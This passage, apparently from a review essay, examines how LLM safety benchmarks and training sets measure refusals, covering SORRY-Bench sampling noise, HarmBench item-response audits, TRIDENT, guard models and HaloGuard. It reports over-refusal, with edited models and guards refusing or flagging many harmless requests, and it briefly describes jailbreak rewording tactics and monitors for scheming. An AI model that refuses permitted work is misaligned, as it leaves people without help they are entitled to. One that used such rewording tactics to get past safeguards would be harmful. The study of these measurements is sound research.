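The same calculation weakens one of SORRY-Bench's more striking results, that in 41 of the 44 topics at least one model refused all ten requests. Even if all 56 models would answer 30% of requests on some topic, each would have a 2.8% chance of refusing all ten, and there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them did. The result is therefore weak evidence that any model reliably refuses requests on those topics. Gemini 1.5 Flash's refusals are better evidence, because it refused all 50 requests in the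 five advice topics, which puts an upper bound of about 6% on the share of such requests it would answer.

Comparing two models on one topic is even harder. If one model answers none of the ten requests, the other has to answer at least five for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test.

The answers can also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on harmless data and tested them with SORRY-Bench. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one version fulfilled 73% of the 440 requests and another 82%. The requests were the same each time, so the difference came from chance in training and in generating the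 answers. If a score over 440 requests can vary by nine percentage points, a score over ten of them could easily vary by more.

While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of SORRY-Bench's ten requests about promoting political beliefs. They dropped those requests and continued with the other 430. Dropping them can't change the overall rate by more than about two percentage points, but it leaves the study with no result for political persuasion.

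### False alarms and pooling

When a dataset has many sub-categories with few requests in each, some will nearly always look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering any harmful request, and it is tested with ten requests on each of 44 topics. On average, about 26 topics will have no failures and about four will have at least two, a measured rate of 20% or more. A developer might spend weeks on those four topics, although the model is no weaker on them than on the rest.

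A statistical test for each topic doesn't solve the problem unless the tester allows for the number of tests. If each of 44 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 90%

With AIR-Bench's 314 categories, the tester should expect about 16 false alarms.

The usual correction is a family-wise cutoff, which limits the chance of any false alarm across all the tests. In the example, this means flagging a topic only if the model answers at least four of its ten requests. The chance of any false alarm among the 44 topics then falls to about 4%. But a topic where the model truly answers 20% of requests, four times the normal rate, would reach the cutoff only 12% of the time.

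| Requests per topic | Failures needed to flag a topic | Chance of catching a topic with a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% |
| 100 | 14 | 95% |

The best remedy is to write 100 requests for each topic, if possible. Otherwise, a tester can pool related topics, such as forgery, fraud and other deceptive crimes. The pooled score is more reliable but less specific. The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that makes almost any pattern look convincing.

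There is some evidence that scores pooled by broad domain agree across different category lists. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) sorted a dataset's 14 categories into SORRY-Bench's four domains. Small models ranked similarly on the two datasets in all four domains, although SORRY-Bench has about three times as many categories. The finer list therefore added little for ranking models by domain.

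Partial pooling is a compromise that keeps the narrow topics. If a model answers x of n requests on a topic and the rate for the whole domain is r, the adjusted estimate is:

adjusted rate = (x + m × r) / (n + m)

The number m determines how strongly the estimate moves towards the domain's rate. It should be large if topics within the domain usually have similar rates. Suppose a model answers three of ten forgery requests, the rate for the domain is 8%, and m is 20. The adjusted rate for forgery is (3 + 1.6)/30, or about 15%, which is still above the domain's 8% but well below the raw 30%. But partial pooling will understate a real weakness if forgery is unlike the rest of its domain.

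### How many scores HarmBench needs

A tester also needs to know which requests belong together. If models that refuse forgery requests almost always refuse fraud requests to the same degree, separate scores for the two add little when comparing models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined this for HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes.

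Stewart and colleagues started with published results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Two judge models had graded each answer, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. They dropped two of the 400 items, which left a table of 81 models by 398 items with an average pass rate of 67%.

They then looked for latent dimensions in this table, which are scales that researchers can't observe directly but can estimate from the pattern of passes and failures. In school tests, for example, if pupils who are good at algebra are nearly always good at geometry, a single scale for mathematical ability may explain both results. A second scale is necessary if some pupils are good at mathematics but poor at reading. Here the language models take the place of pupils, and the question is whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests can explain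 the whole table.

With one dimension, a standard formula for the chance that model i passes item j is:

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θᵢ is the model's position on the scale, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If aⱼ = 2 and θᵢ = 1, the model has an 88% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 2. With several dimensions, each model has a separate θ for each dimension.

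Stewart and colleagues fitted their statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. They repeated this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to what happened. If y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p is the predicted chance of a pass:

log-loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

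Predicting a 67% chance of passing every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The main results were much better than this:

| Dimensions | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result | Quantities fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (the best version) | 0.322 | 72% | 1,275 |
| Three, by task type | 0.258 | 77% | 1,039 |
| Seven, by harm domain | 0.255 | 77% | 1,363 |

The three task types are direct requests (199 items), requests with added context (99) and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). The seven harm domains are HarmBench's own categories. The three-dimensional version beat the best one-dimensional version in all five splits. It had fewer parameters to fit, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage.

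Stewart and colleagues also had the program find between two and ten dimensions without labels. These versions scored about 0.28, better than one dimension but worse than either set of labels. The labels therefore seem to capture real differences between items, though the unlabelled versions had many more quantities to estimate from only 81 models.

#### Copyright

Copyright differs most from the other sub-categories. Models' positions on direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79, while their positions on copyright requests had a correlation of 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, and only partly on whether it recognises the request as harmful. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, found a similar result with its multidimensional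 analysis, BenchMIRT. Direct and contextual items aligned closely with safety, but copyright items did not.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one in every split, but the second dimension lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Even this small gain is slightly doubtful. On the full set, the one-dimensional formula they used for this comparison had a log-loss of 0.470, while a simpler formula that treats every item as equally discriminating scored 0.330. The higher loss may therefore come partly from difficulty in estimating the formula. They didn't report the simpler formula's result without the copyright items.

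#### Differences between developers

If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, two models at the same point on the scale should be equally likely to pass each item, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They grouped the models into three bands by estimated ability, then looked for items that one company's models passed more often than the other company's models in the same band.

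Testing each item separately at the 5% level flagged 94 of the 398 items. About 20 would be expected by chance, so chance alone didn't explain the result, but the tests couldn't show which items were false alarms. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 tables with no difference between the companies and used them to set a family-wise cutoff. Only 13 items passed. When the researchers estimated ability separately for each task type, the number fell to one.

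A single score had made some differences between kinds of task look like peculiarities of individual items. Suppose one company's models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's are better at refusing contextual ones. If the models were matched only on overall score, both differences would remain as unexplained gaps on particular items. Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate ability estimates are calculated from the same items being tested, so they may absorb real differences between the companies. Scoring each harm domain separately left two items flagged, both about cybercrime.

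#### What follows for finer labels

HarmBench needs more than one score, but the audit gives little support for dividing it by harm. Dividing it into seven harm domains gave a log-loss only 0.003 lower than dividing it into three task types, and the task types scored better on two standard measures that penalise complexity. Both divisions make copyright a separate category, which probably explains much of why they do better than a single score. A fairer test of whether the kind of harm matters would have left out the copyright items and compared the other six domains with the other two task types.

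The audit didn't test finer sub-categories. Xie and colleagues count 22 narrower kinds of behaviour in HarmBench, which would have about 18 items each. The non-copyright domains were strongly correlated, often between 0.65 and 0.85, so sub-categories within one domain might be even more strongly correlated. That would make partial pooling reasonable for most of them.

Narrow scores could still be useful. The audit looks for patterns that help predict results across 81 models. If only one model had an unusual weakness in forgery, a forgery dimension would hardly improve the predictions for the other 80, but that model's developer would still want to know about the weakness.

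Stewart and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and they aren't independent because models from the same company share training methods. The judge models may be biased, and counting only perfect scores as passes discards information. The results also come from one release of one leaderboard and might differ with HarmBench's original classifier.

Another analysis of the same leaderboard data is more favorable to a single scale. AIMS, a Stanford project on AI measurement, has a page on the benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues that reports an AUC of 0.924 for a one-dimensional model. This means that when one passed and one failed result are picked at random, the statistical model gives the passed one a higher predicted chance of passing 92.4% of the time. The two findings are compatible because one scale can rank results well even if several scales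 give more accurate probabilities.

### When nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. Stewart and colleagues had planned to consider four of HELM Safety's datasets, but three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. A table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows the effect for six models available in late 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1:

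| Dataset | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 (Grok-4) | 0.98 (GPT-5) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 (Grok-4) | 1.00 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Anthropic's red-team data | 0.96 (Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1) | 1.00 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| XSTest | 0.95 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.99 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Average, including a test of social bias | 0.84 (Grok-4) | 0.98 (GPT-5) |

Grok-4 averages 0.84 but scores only 0.40 on HarmBench. Four nearly saturated datasets raise the average, which hides this weakness unless scores are also reported by dataset. Dividing SimpleSafetyTests into finer categories would reveal very little, because there are hardly any failures to distribute among them.

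More labels can even be misleading at this stage. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests on every topic, a topic with ten requests has a 90% chance of showing no failures. In a list of 44 topics, about 40 would have perfect scores and the other four would show failure rates of 10% or more, purely by chance. Repeating the test with new requests would probably find failures in different topics.

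Whether a dataset is saturated depends on which models are tested. AIMS marks HarmBench as saturated, perhaps because the best models score close to the maximum, but HarmBench scores still varied enough across the 81 models for Stewart and colleagues to analyse. AIMS also marks *XSTest* as saturated. Either dataset might still separate weaker models, and a developer can use a saturated test to check that an update hasn't damaged a model's refusals.

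Harder versions of the same requests can restore the differences in scores without any new labels. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of SORRY-Bench's plain requests, but between 82% and 95% when Xie and colleagues reworded them with various persuasion techniques, keeping the topics the same. If a model refuses every plain forgery request, rewording those requests is likely to reveal more than dividing forgery into passports, permits and diplomas.

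Testers are also tempted to drop saturated items, which nearly every model passes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a 2026 study of adaptive testing, which chooses each item based on a model's earlier answers. The method recovered full rankings of models with less than 20% of the usual resources, and the paper's own results agree. Adaptive testing is sensible for ranking models. But saturated items contribute little to a ranking, so an adaptive test may skip them and fail to detect that a new model has become worse on one topic.

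Finally, models with similar refusal rates on harmful requests may differ greatly on benign ones. *RefusalBench*, a test about biological research, found nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates for benign prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. More sub-categories of dangerous prompts would not have revealed this difference, because it appears only when the test includes benign prompts.

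## Whether training on more sub-categories protects a model more widely

A model that learns to refuse forgery requests may also start to refuse requests about smuggling. The value of extra sub-categories in training data depends largely on how far refusals transfer in this way. A few hundred requests about any one crime would be enough if refusals transferred completely, but without any transfer the model would be unprotected against every sub-category missing from its training data. Researchers have mostly tested this with broad domains and found partial transfer.

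### How TRIDENT spreads its requests

Wu and colleagues designed TRIDENT to cover common and rare harms with little human work. They started from 14 harm domains and had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B do most of the writing:

1. The model wrote scenarios for each domain, such as someone using programming tools to hide malicious code.
2. For each scenario it invented a persona, with an occupation, a personality and past experiences.
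3. It then invented people connected to that persona. A manipulative hacker, for example, led to a reclusive developer who builds phishing tools.
4. It played each persona and wrote requests in that person's voice.
5. Llama Guard 3 classified the requests, and the researchers kept only the unsafe ones. They also removed requests whose wording was too close to an earlier one.

The researchers hoped that the chain of acquaintances would reach harms outside the 14 domains. It may have reached few, because Llama Guard 3 checks for harms in those same domains and could have discarded others as safe.

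This left 26,311 requests in the core set. To compare it with six older datasets, the researchers sorted requests from all seven into 100 sub-categories and calculated each dataset's entropy, which is higher when requests are spread more evenly. TRIDENT scored 6.21, and the others ranged from 5.08 for AttaQ to 5.56 for WildChat. The paper doesn't give a unit, but these values must be in bits, because entropy calculated with natural logarithms couldn't exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6. TRIDENT's score is therefore equivalent to an even spread over 2^6.21, or about 74, sub-categories, and the others' scores to an even spread over between 34 and 47.

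The comparison probably used samples instead of the full datasets. Wu and colleagues also report a variance of 557 in the number of requests per sub-category for TRIDENT. With all 26,311 requests, the average would be 263 per sub-category, and with such a small variance the entropy would be almost at its maximum of 6.64. A variance of 557 and an entropy of 6.21 are possible together only if the average was 40 or less. Samples of about 3,000 requests, the size the researchers used for training, would fit these figures. TRIDENT can still be the most even dataset, but the counts for rare sub-categories must be small.

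A bigger concern is that generating, filtering and evaluating the data all depend on the same taxonomy of 14 domains. The domains supplied the scenarios, Llama Guard 3 filtered by them, and GPT-4o divided them into the 100 sub-categories used to measure coverage. A dataset built from a different taxonomy could be just as varied but still look uneven when measured against these sub-categories.

Wu and colleagues checked for this by reclassifying all seven datasets with two taxonomies from other research groups, one with seven categories and one with eight. They published the share of requests in each category, from which the effective numbers follow:

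| Taxonomy | TRIDENT | Most even older dataset | Least even older dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT's 100 sub-categories | 74 | 47 (WildChat) | 34 (AttaQ) |
| Seven categories | 6.5 | 5.6 (WildBreak) | 1.9 (AART) |
| Eight categories | 7.7 | 6.3 (WildBreak) | 2.2 (AART) |

TRIDENT still leads on both outside lists, so its even coverage isn't just a result of using its own taxonomy. Its lead over the next dataset shrinks from 57% to about 20%, partly because a score of 7.7 out of 8 leaves little room for improvement. The lists are too short to show whether TRIDENT also covers narrow harms, such as forgery, more evenly.

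Some of the 100 sub-categories, such as "Sex Education Material" and "Clinical Depression", aren't obviously harms. The filter should have removed harmless requests on these subjects, but it makes mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the example answers using instructions that described every request as malicious, so any harmless request that got through would teach a model to treat an ordinary question as suspicious.

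### Evenness and protection

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 requests with safe answers from each dataset. They report that training on TRIDENT reduced attack success by 20% compared with the best older dataset. That result comes from TRIDENT's second set, which adds jailbreak tactics, so it can't be credited to the sub-categories alone.

The researchers trained a model on 3,000 requests from the core set in a separate experiment. The original model had the same attack success rates in both experiments on three benchmarks, so the results for those should be comparable:

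| Training data | Effective sub-categories | HarmBench | StrongReject | SC-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | – | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| AttaQ | 34 | 1% | 7% | 16% |
| AART | 37 | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| SAFE-RLHF | 38 | 4% | 19% | 22% |
| WildBreak | 45 | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| HH-RLHF | 46 | 7% | 23% | 28% |
| WildChat | 47 | 7% | 20% | 11% |
| TRIDENT core set | 74 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| TRIDENT with jailbreak tactics | Not reported | 2% | 9% | 8% |

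On HarmBench, the least even dataset gave the lowest attack success rate, and the most even one gave the highest of any trained model. The core set did better on the other two benchmarks, but AART beat it on all three with half as many effective sub-categories. These results suggest that evenness over the 100 sub-categories is not the main source of protection.

The datasets differ in many ways besides evenness, so these results don't show that uneven data is better. AttaQ, AART, WildBreak and WildChat came without suitable answers, so Wu and colleagues wrote answers for them with TRIDENT's method. HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworker data) and SAFE-RLHF kept their existing answers. The model trained on HH-RLHF responded to 46% of the HarmBench requests without refusing, versus 41% for the original model, so the HH-RLHF examples evidently did little to encourage refusals. AttaQ's requests may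 also resemble HarmBench's more closely than TRIDENT's do.

The difference between AttaQ's 1% and the 2% for TRIDENT with jailbreak tactics is too small to mean much. GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers, gave both models the same average harm score of 1.64 out of 5. When three people scored answers, AttaQ's rate was 3% and TRIDENT's was 2%.

TRIDENT's second set also had two advantages in the main comparison. Its wrapped requests had all got past Llama 3.1 8B, the model the researchers then trained. The researchers also reworded two of the benchmarks using tactics from the set, putting XSTest's requests into the past tense and adding personas to AdvBench's.

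Further experiments kept the intents roughly constant and varied the wording. In one, a language model rewrote the core set in simpler vocabulary without changing what the requests asked for. Training on the rewritten requests left attack success on HarmBench at 20%, about the same as with no safety data, although it lowered the rates on StrongReject and SC-Safety. In another, training on requests that were all in the past tense gave an attack success rate of 8% on HarmBench, compared with 2% for the same requests with a mixture of tactics. The wording of the examples can therefore matter a great deal even when the harms they cover stay the same.

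### Two domains against fourteen

Wu and colleagues came closest to isolating intent when they compared a model trained on the two crime domains with one trained on all 14. They used only requests of 20 to 50 tokens, to keep the language similar, and attacked both models with TRIDENT requests from each domain. The model trained only on crime did better than the other only in the crime domains.

They also found that both models were safer than the original. Learning to refuse requests about crime therefore partly carried over to subjects such as defamation and elections, and training on the extra domains added more protection.

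The transfer may have been unusually easy, however. When Wu and colleagues mapped the requests by similarity, those about violent and non-violent crime were spread across the whole map, while those in the other 12 domains formed distinct clusters. A model trained only on defamation and elections might have learned much less about the other domains. The test requests also came from the same pipeline as the training requests, so they shared its style and its gaps.

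The two crime domains contain 23 of the 100 sub-categories, so the wider training set had more sub-categories as well as more domains. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train two models on the same number of requests from all 14 domains. For each domain, one model would train on requests from a single sub-category, such as forgery for non-violent crime, and the other would train on requests from all the domain's sub-categories.

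### Balanced and random samples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test of balance in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and developers can limit the damage by adding safety examples. To learn which examples to add, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 harmless instructions plus a small safety set, which they drew either at random from a pool of 2,483 examples or in equal numbers from each harm category. A language model had assigned the categories using BeaverTails' 14-category taxonomy.

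They then measured attack success on SALAD-Bench:

| Safety examples | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

Balancing the categories made a noticeable difference only with 150 examples, and even then the confidence intervals (±3.7 for random and ±1.1 for balanced) overlap slightly. Using 350 random examples instead of 150 lowered the rate by 17 percentage points, about four times as much as balancing did. A random sample of a few hundred examples probably includes most of the 14 categories anyway.

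Choosing examples in which the assistant clearly refuses a harmful request also helped. A balanced sample of 150 such examples gave 20.4%. Some examples in the pool contain harmless requests or answers that don't refuse, and these seem to give a weaker signal.

The results favour balance mainly when a developer uses very few safety examples. Developers have good reason to use few, because Pham and colleagues found that models refused more harmless requests as the safety set grew. But fine sub-categories are hardest to use in a small set. Dividing 150 examples among 14 categories gives about 11 each, while dividing them among 100 sub-categories would give only one or two each. The researchers leave finer distinctions to future work.

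Balanced sampling also can't add harms that the pool lacks. The examples came from rewritten prompts in Anthropic's red-team data, which had no attacks asking for malicious code, so neither sampling method could have added any.

Some developers assume that variety helps. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a safety training set of 1,000 examples. Its designers made diversity their first principle, including diversity across eight harm categories, and they cite research showing that training on varied tasks helps models with unseen tasks. The analogy is reasonable, but it may not hold for harmful requests, because the correct response to most of them is nearly the same.

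### Leaving topics out

Removing a topic from the training data is a more direct way to test transfer. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with a small guard model that they trained on WildGuardMix. They picked four risk topics at random, removed every training example about them, and compared the result with the same guard trained on everything. The scores are F1, the combination of precision and recall:

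| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assistance with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard did about as well on three of the topics when its training included no examples of them. Fraud requests, for instance, apparently share many of their recognisable features with other harmful requests. The exception was copyright, which also differed from the other categories in Stewart and colleagues' analysis of HarmBench. A request to reproduce a novel contains no threat, weapon or victim, so training on other harms may do little to help the guard recognise it.

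The drop for copyright may be worse than it looks. WildGuardMix gives topics only to harmful prompts. If the test for each topic contained nothing else, precision would always be 100% and F1 would depend only on recall R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), so R = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 87.3 would then correspond to a recall of 77%, and an F1 of 62.2 to 45%. Without copyright examples, the guard would miss more than half of the copyright requests instead of about a quarter.

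Islam and Surdeanu tested only four topics, each about as broad as one of TRIDENT's domains. If training transfers this well between broad topics, it might transfer even better between neighbouring sub-categories such as forgery and fraud, and a developer could leave some of them out with little loss of protection. But this may not apply to chat models, because a guard only has to classify requests as harmful or not, while a chat model might not refuse every request it can identify as harmful.

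Transfer can be less reliable for more unusual failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports on guard models that detect several kinds of misbehaviour, including jailbreaks, sycophancy and scheming. Training one guard on a wider range of these consistently helped it detect scheming when its training data had no examples of scheming. For some other unseen kinds of failure, more varied training made no difference or reduced the number the guard caught. These are kinds of model behaviour, not sub-categories of user request, so the result is only indirect evidence that more variety does not always help.

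A guard model may recognise a new kind of harm as unsafe but fail to detect that it is new. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half of the categories from a taxonomy and found that most guard models struggled to identify the unsafe content that no longer fitted. If a developer relies on such a guard to find gaps in a list of sub-categories, it may assign new harms to existing sub-categories instead.

### Refusals that spread from one category

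Transfer also occurs in chat models, sometimes further than a developer would want. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tried to make models refuse one category of harm at a time. They first identified a small part of the model, under 5% of its parameters, that seemed most involved in refusing requests in that category. They then trained two copies on the same harmful requests, one to refuse (θ⁺) and one to comply (θ⁻), and changed only those parameters. Finally, they added the difference to the original model θ₀:

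θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The number α sets the strength of the change. Applying the change to Llama 3.1 8B with requests about crime raised the refusal rate for harmful crime requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, but for harmless requests only from 1.2% to 2.6%.

The change also made the model refuse more requests on other subjects. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, which covers a wide range of topics, rose from 75.0% to 95.2%. Kasliwal and colleagues found that the parts of the model involved in refusing overlap substantially between categories, which would explain why training on crime has such wide effects.

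Some of that spread may be unwelcome. SORRY-Bench's five advice topics make up about 11% of its requests, and the edited model answered fewer than 5% of all requests. It must therefore have refused more than half of the requests for advice, although nothing in its training concerned legal or medical questions. People who think a model should answer such questions would count this as over-refusal. A few examples from other domains, with the right response to each, could teach the model when not to refuse, so wider coverage could be useful even where refusals transfer easily.

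### A shared signal and what is left over

An experiment on models' internal activity suggests why transfer might be strong but incomplete. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of the 11 categories in CatQA, they wrote 100 pairs of requests that matched in topic and form but differed in intent. In one pair, both requests involve a hidden indoor growing operation, but one is for illegal cannabis and the other is for heirloom tomatoes.

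They recorded the numbers inside the model at the end of each request and subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. This gave a direction v_c for each category c. They did the same with a mixture of all the categories to get a general direction for harm. If ĝ is that general direction scaled to length 1, the part specific to the category is:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · ĝ)ĝ

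For example, if ĝ = (1, 0) and v_c = (3, 4), the general part is (3, 0) and the specific part is (0, 4). The real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

The researchers then added the specific part to the model's activity while it processed a harmless instruction, and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. If the general direction contained all the model's information about harmfulness, this should have had no effect. For hate and harassment and for adult content, all three models became much more likely to answer yes. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the remaining categories had little or none. The ranking of categories by effect was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

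Refusals followed a less regular pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, the specific part for hate raised the share of "harmful" verdicts by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless instructions. The part for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions. Recognising a harm and refusing to help with it therefore seem to be partly separate, which is another reason not to assume that results for guard models apply to chat models.

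A shared signal would let training on one category protect against others, and the category-specific parts could explain why some protection doesn't carry over. But Park and colleagues didn't train a model on one category and test it on another. They also averaged requests from five sub-categories within each category, so their results can't show whether counterfeiting, for instance, has its own signal or shares one with other kinds of fraud.

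### Benign mirrors

The best argument for training on very fine sub-categories is that they make harmless counterparts easier to write. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls these counterparts "benign mirrors" and describes writing one for every harmful sub-category in its taxonomy.

The mirrors change the purpose of a request in one of nine ways, such as making it historical, legal, journalistic or forensic. A mirror for forgery might be about court cases over forged permits. Each mirror must mention four to six real things, such as statutes, cases or agencies, and includes an instruction to leave out operational detail. The developers checked these real-world references and found that about 3% were wrong. Their software treats a missing mirror as an error.

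They also applied the same disguises, such as role-play or a block of code, to both harmful requests and their mirrors, so the guard couldn't learn that role-play is a sign of harm. Finally, they kept each pair together when dividing the data into training and test sets. If a pair were split, the guard might recognise the topic from training and appear to have learned more than it had.

The full dataset has 1,259,451 prompts in 46 languages. Of these, 35% are harmful requests, 48% are harmless requests close to a harmful sub-category, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The 2,416 harmful sub-categories have an average of about 182 harmful prompts each, including translations.

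The developers tested the guard on seven benchmarks and report an average F1 of 90.9 for the small version, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The best of the other open guards, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.0 with 7 billion parameters. The small version wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

The average F1 score does not fully capture over-refusal, because two of the seven benchmarks, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful requests. A guard that flagged everything would score 100 on both, so these two benchmarks raise the average of an overcautious guard.

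The training data also resembles four of the seven benchmarks, because the developers used real prompts as style examples, including the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both versions of Aegis. They left out the test portions. The guard's largest leads over the best competing guard were on two of these four benchmarks, at 7.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.0 on WildGuardTest. On the three benchmarks whose prompts aren't among the listed sources, it averaged 94.1 compared with 90.9 for PolyGuard-Qwen, and the whole difference came from OpenAI's moderation set. The guard's advantage is probably real but may be less general than the overall average suggests.

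Results for the version with 4 billion parameters are harder to interpret because the report gives two sets of error rates. In one table, the model wrongly flags 4.7% of safe prompts and misses 7.7% of harmful ones, while in another the rates are 3.5% and 9.6%. The larger model's main improvement over the small one is catching more harmful prompts according to the first table, but wrongly flagging fewer safe ones according to the second.

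None of the published experiments isolates the effect of the fine taxonomy. The developers didn't train a version on the same amount of data from only the 29 harmful policies, or one with the 2,416 harmful sub-categories but no mirrors. HaloGuard also differs from the other guards in its base model, amount of data, use of disguises and style of prompts, and any of these could account for its higher score. A fair test would train three guards on the same number of harmful and harmless pairs, one set written from the 29 policies, one from the 380 categories below them and one from all 2,416 sub-categories, and compare the guards on prompts from an unrelated source.

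There is better evidence that the harmless examples matter. The harmless requests that sharply reduced over-refusal in Jiang and colleagues' experiment came from a dataset with just 13 risk categories, so that improvement didn't require thousands of sub-categories.

Islam and Surdeanu also found that the choice of training data can greatly change over-refusal. They trained the same guard on different datasets and tested it on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The guard wrongly flagged 40.0% of these prompts after training on Aegis 2.0, but only 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix. Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories plus nine finer ones, and WildGuardMix has about 14, so the number of categories can't explain this sevenfold difference.

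Fine sub-categories with mirrors don't reliably prevent over-refusal either. On PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, the small HaloGuard wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe English prompts, about five times its rate on the seven English benchmarks. The rate was 68.5% for Hindi and 62.7% for Thai, although the training data included both languages and translations of the mirrors. The larger version's rates were only slightly lower, at 60.7% and 52.6%. The developers attribute this to having less training data in those languages and recommend adding more harmless examples. This suggests that a mirror for every harmful sub-category is not enough when a language has too few examples.
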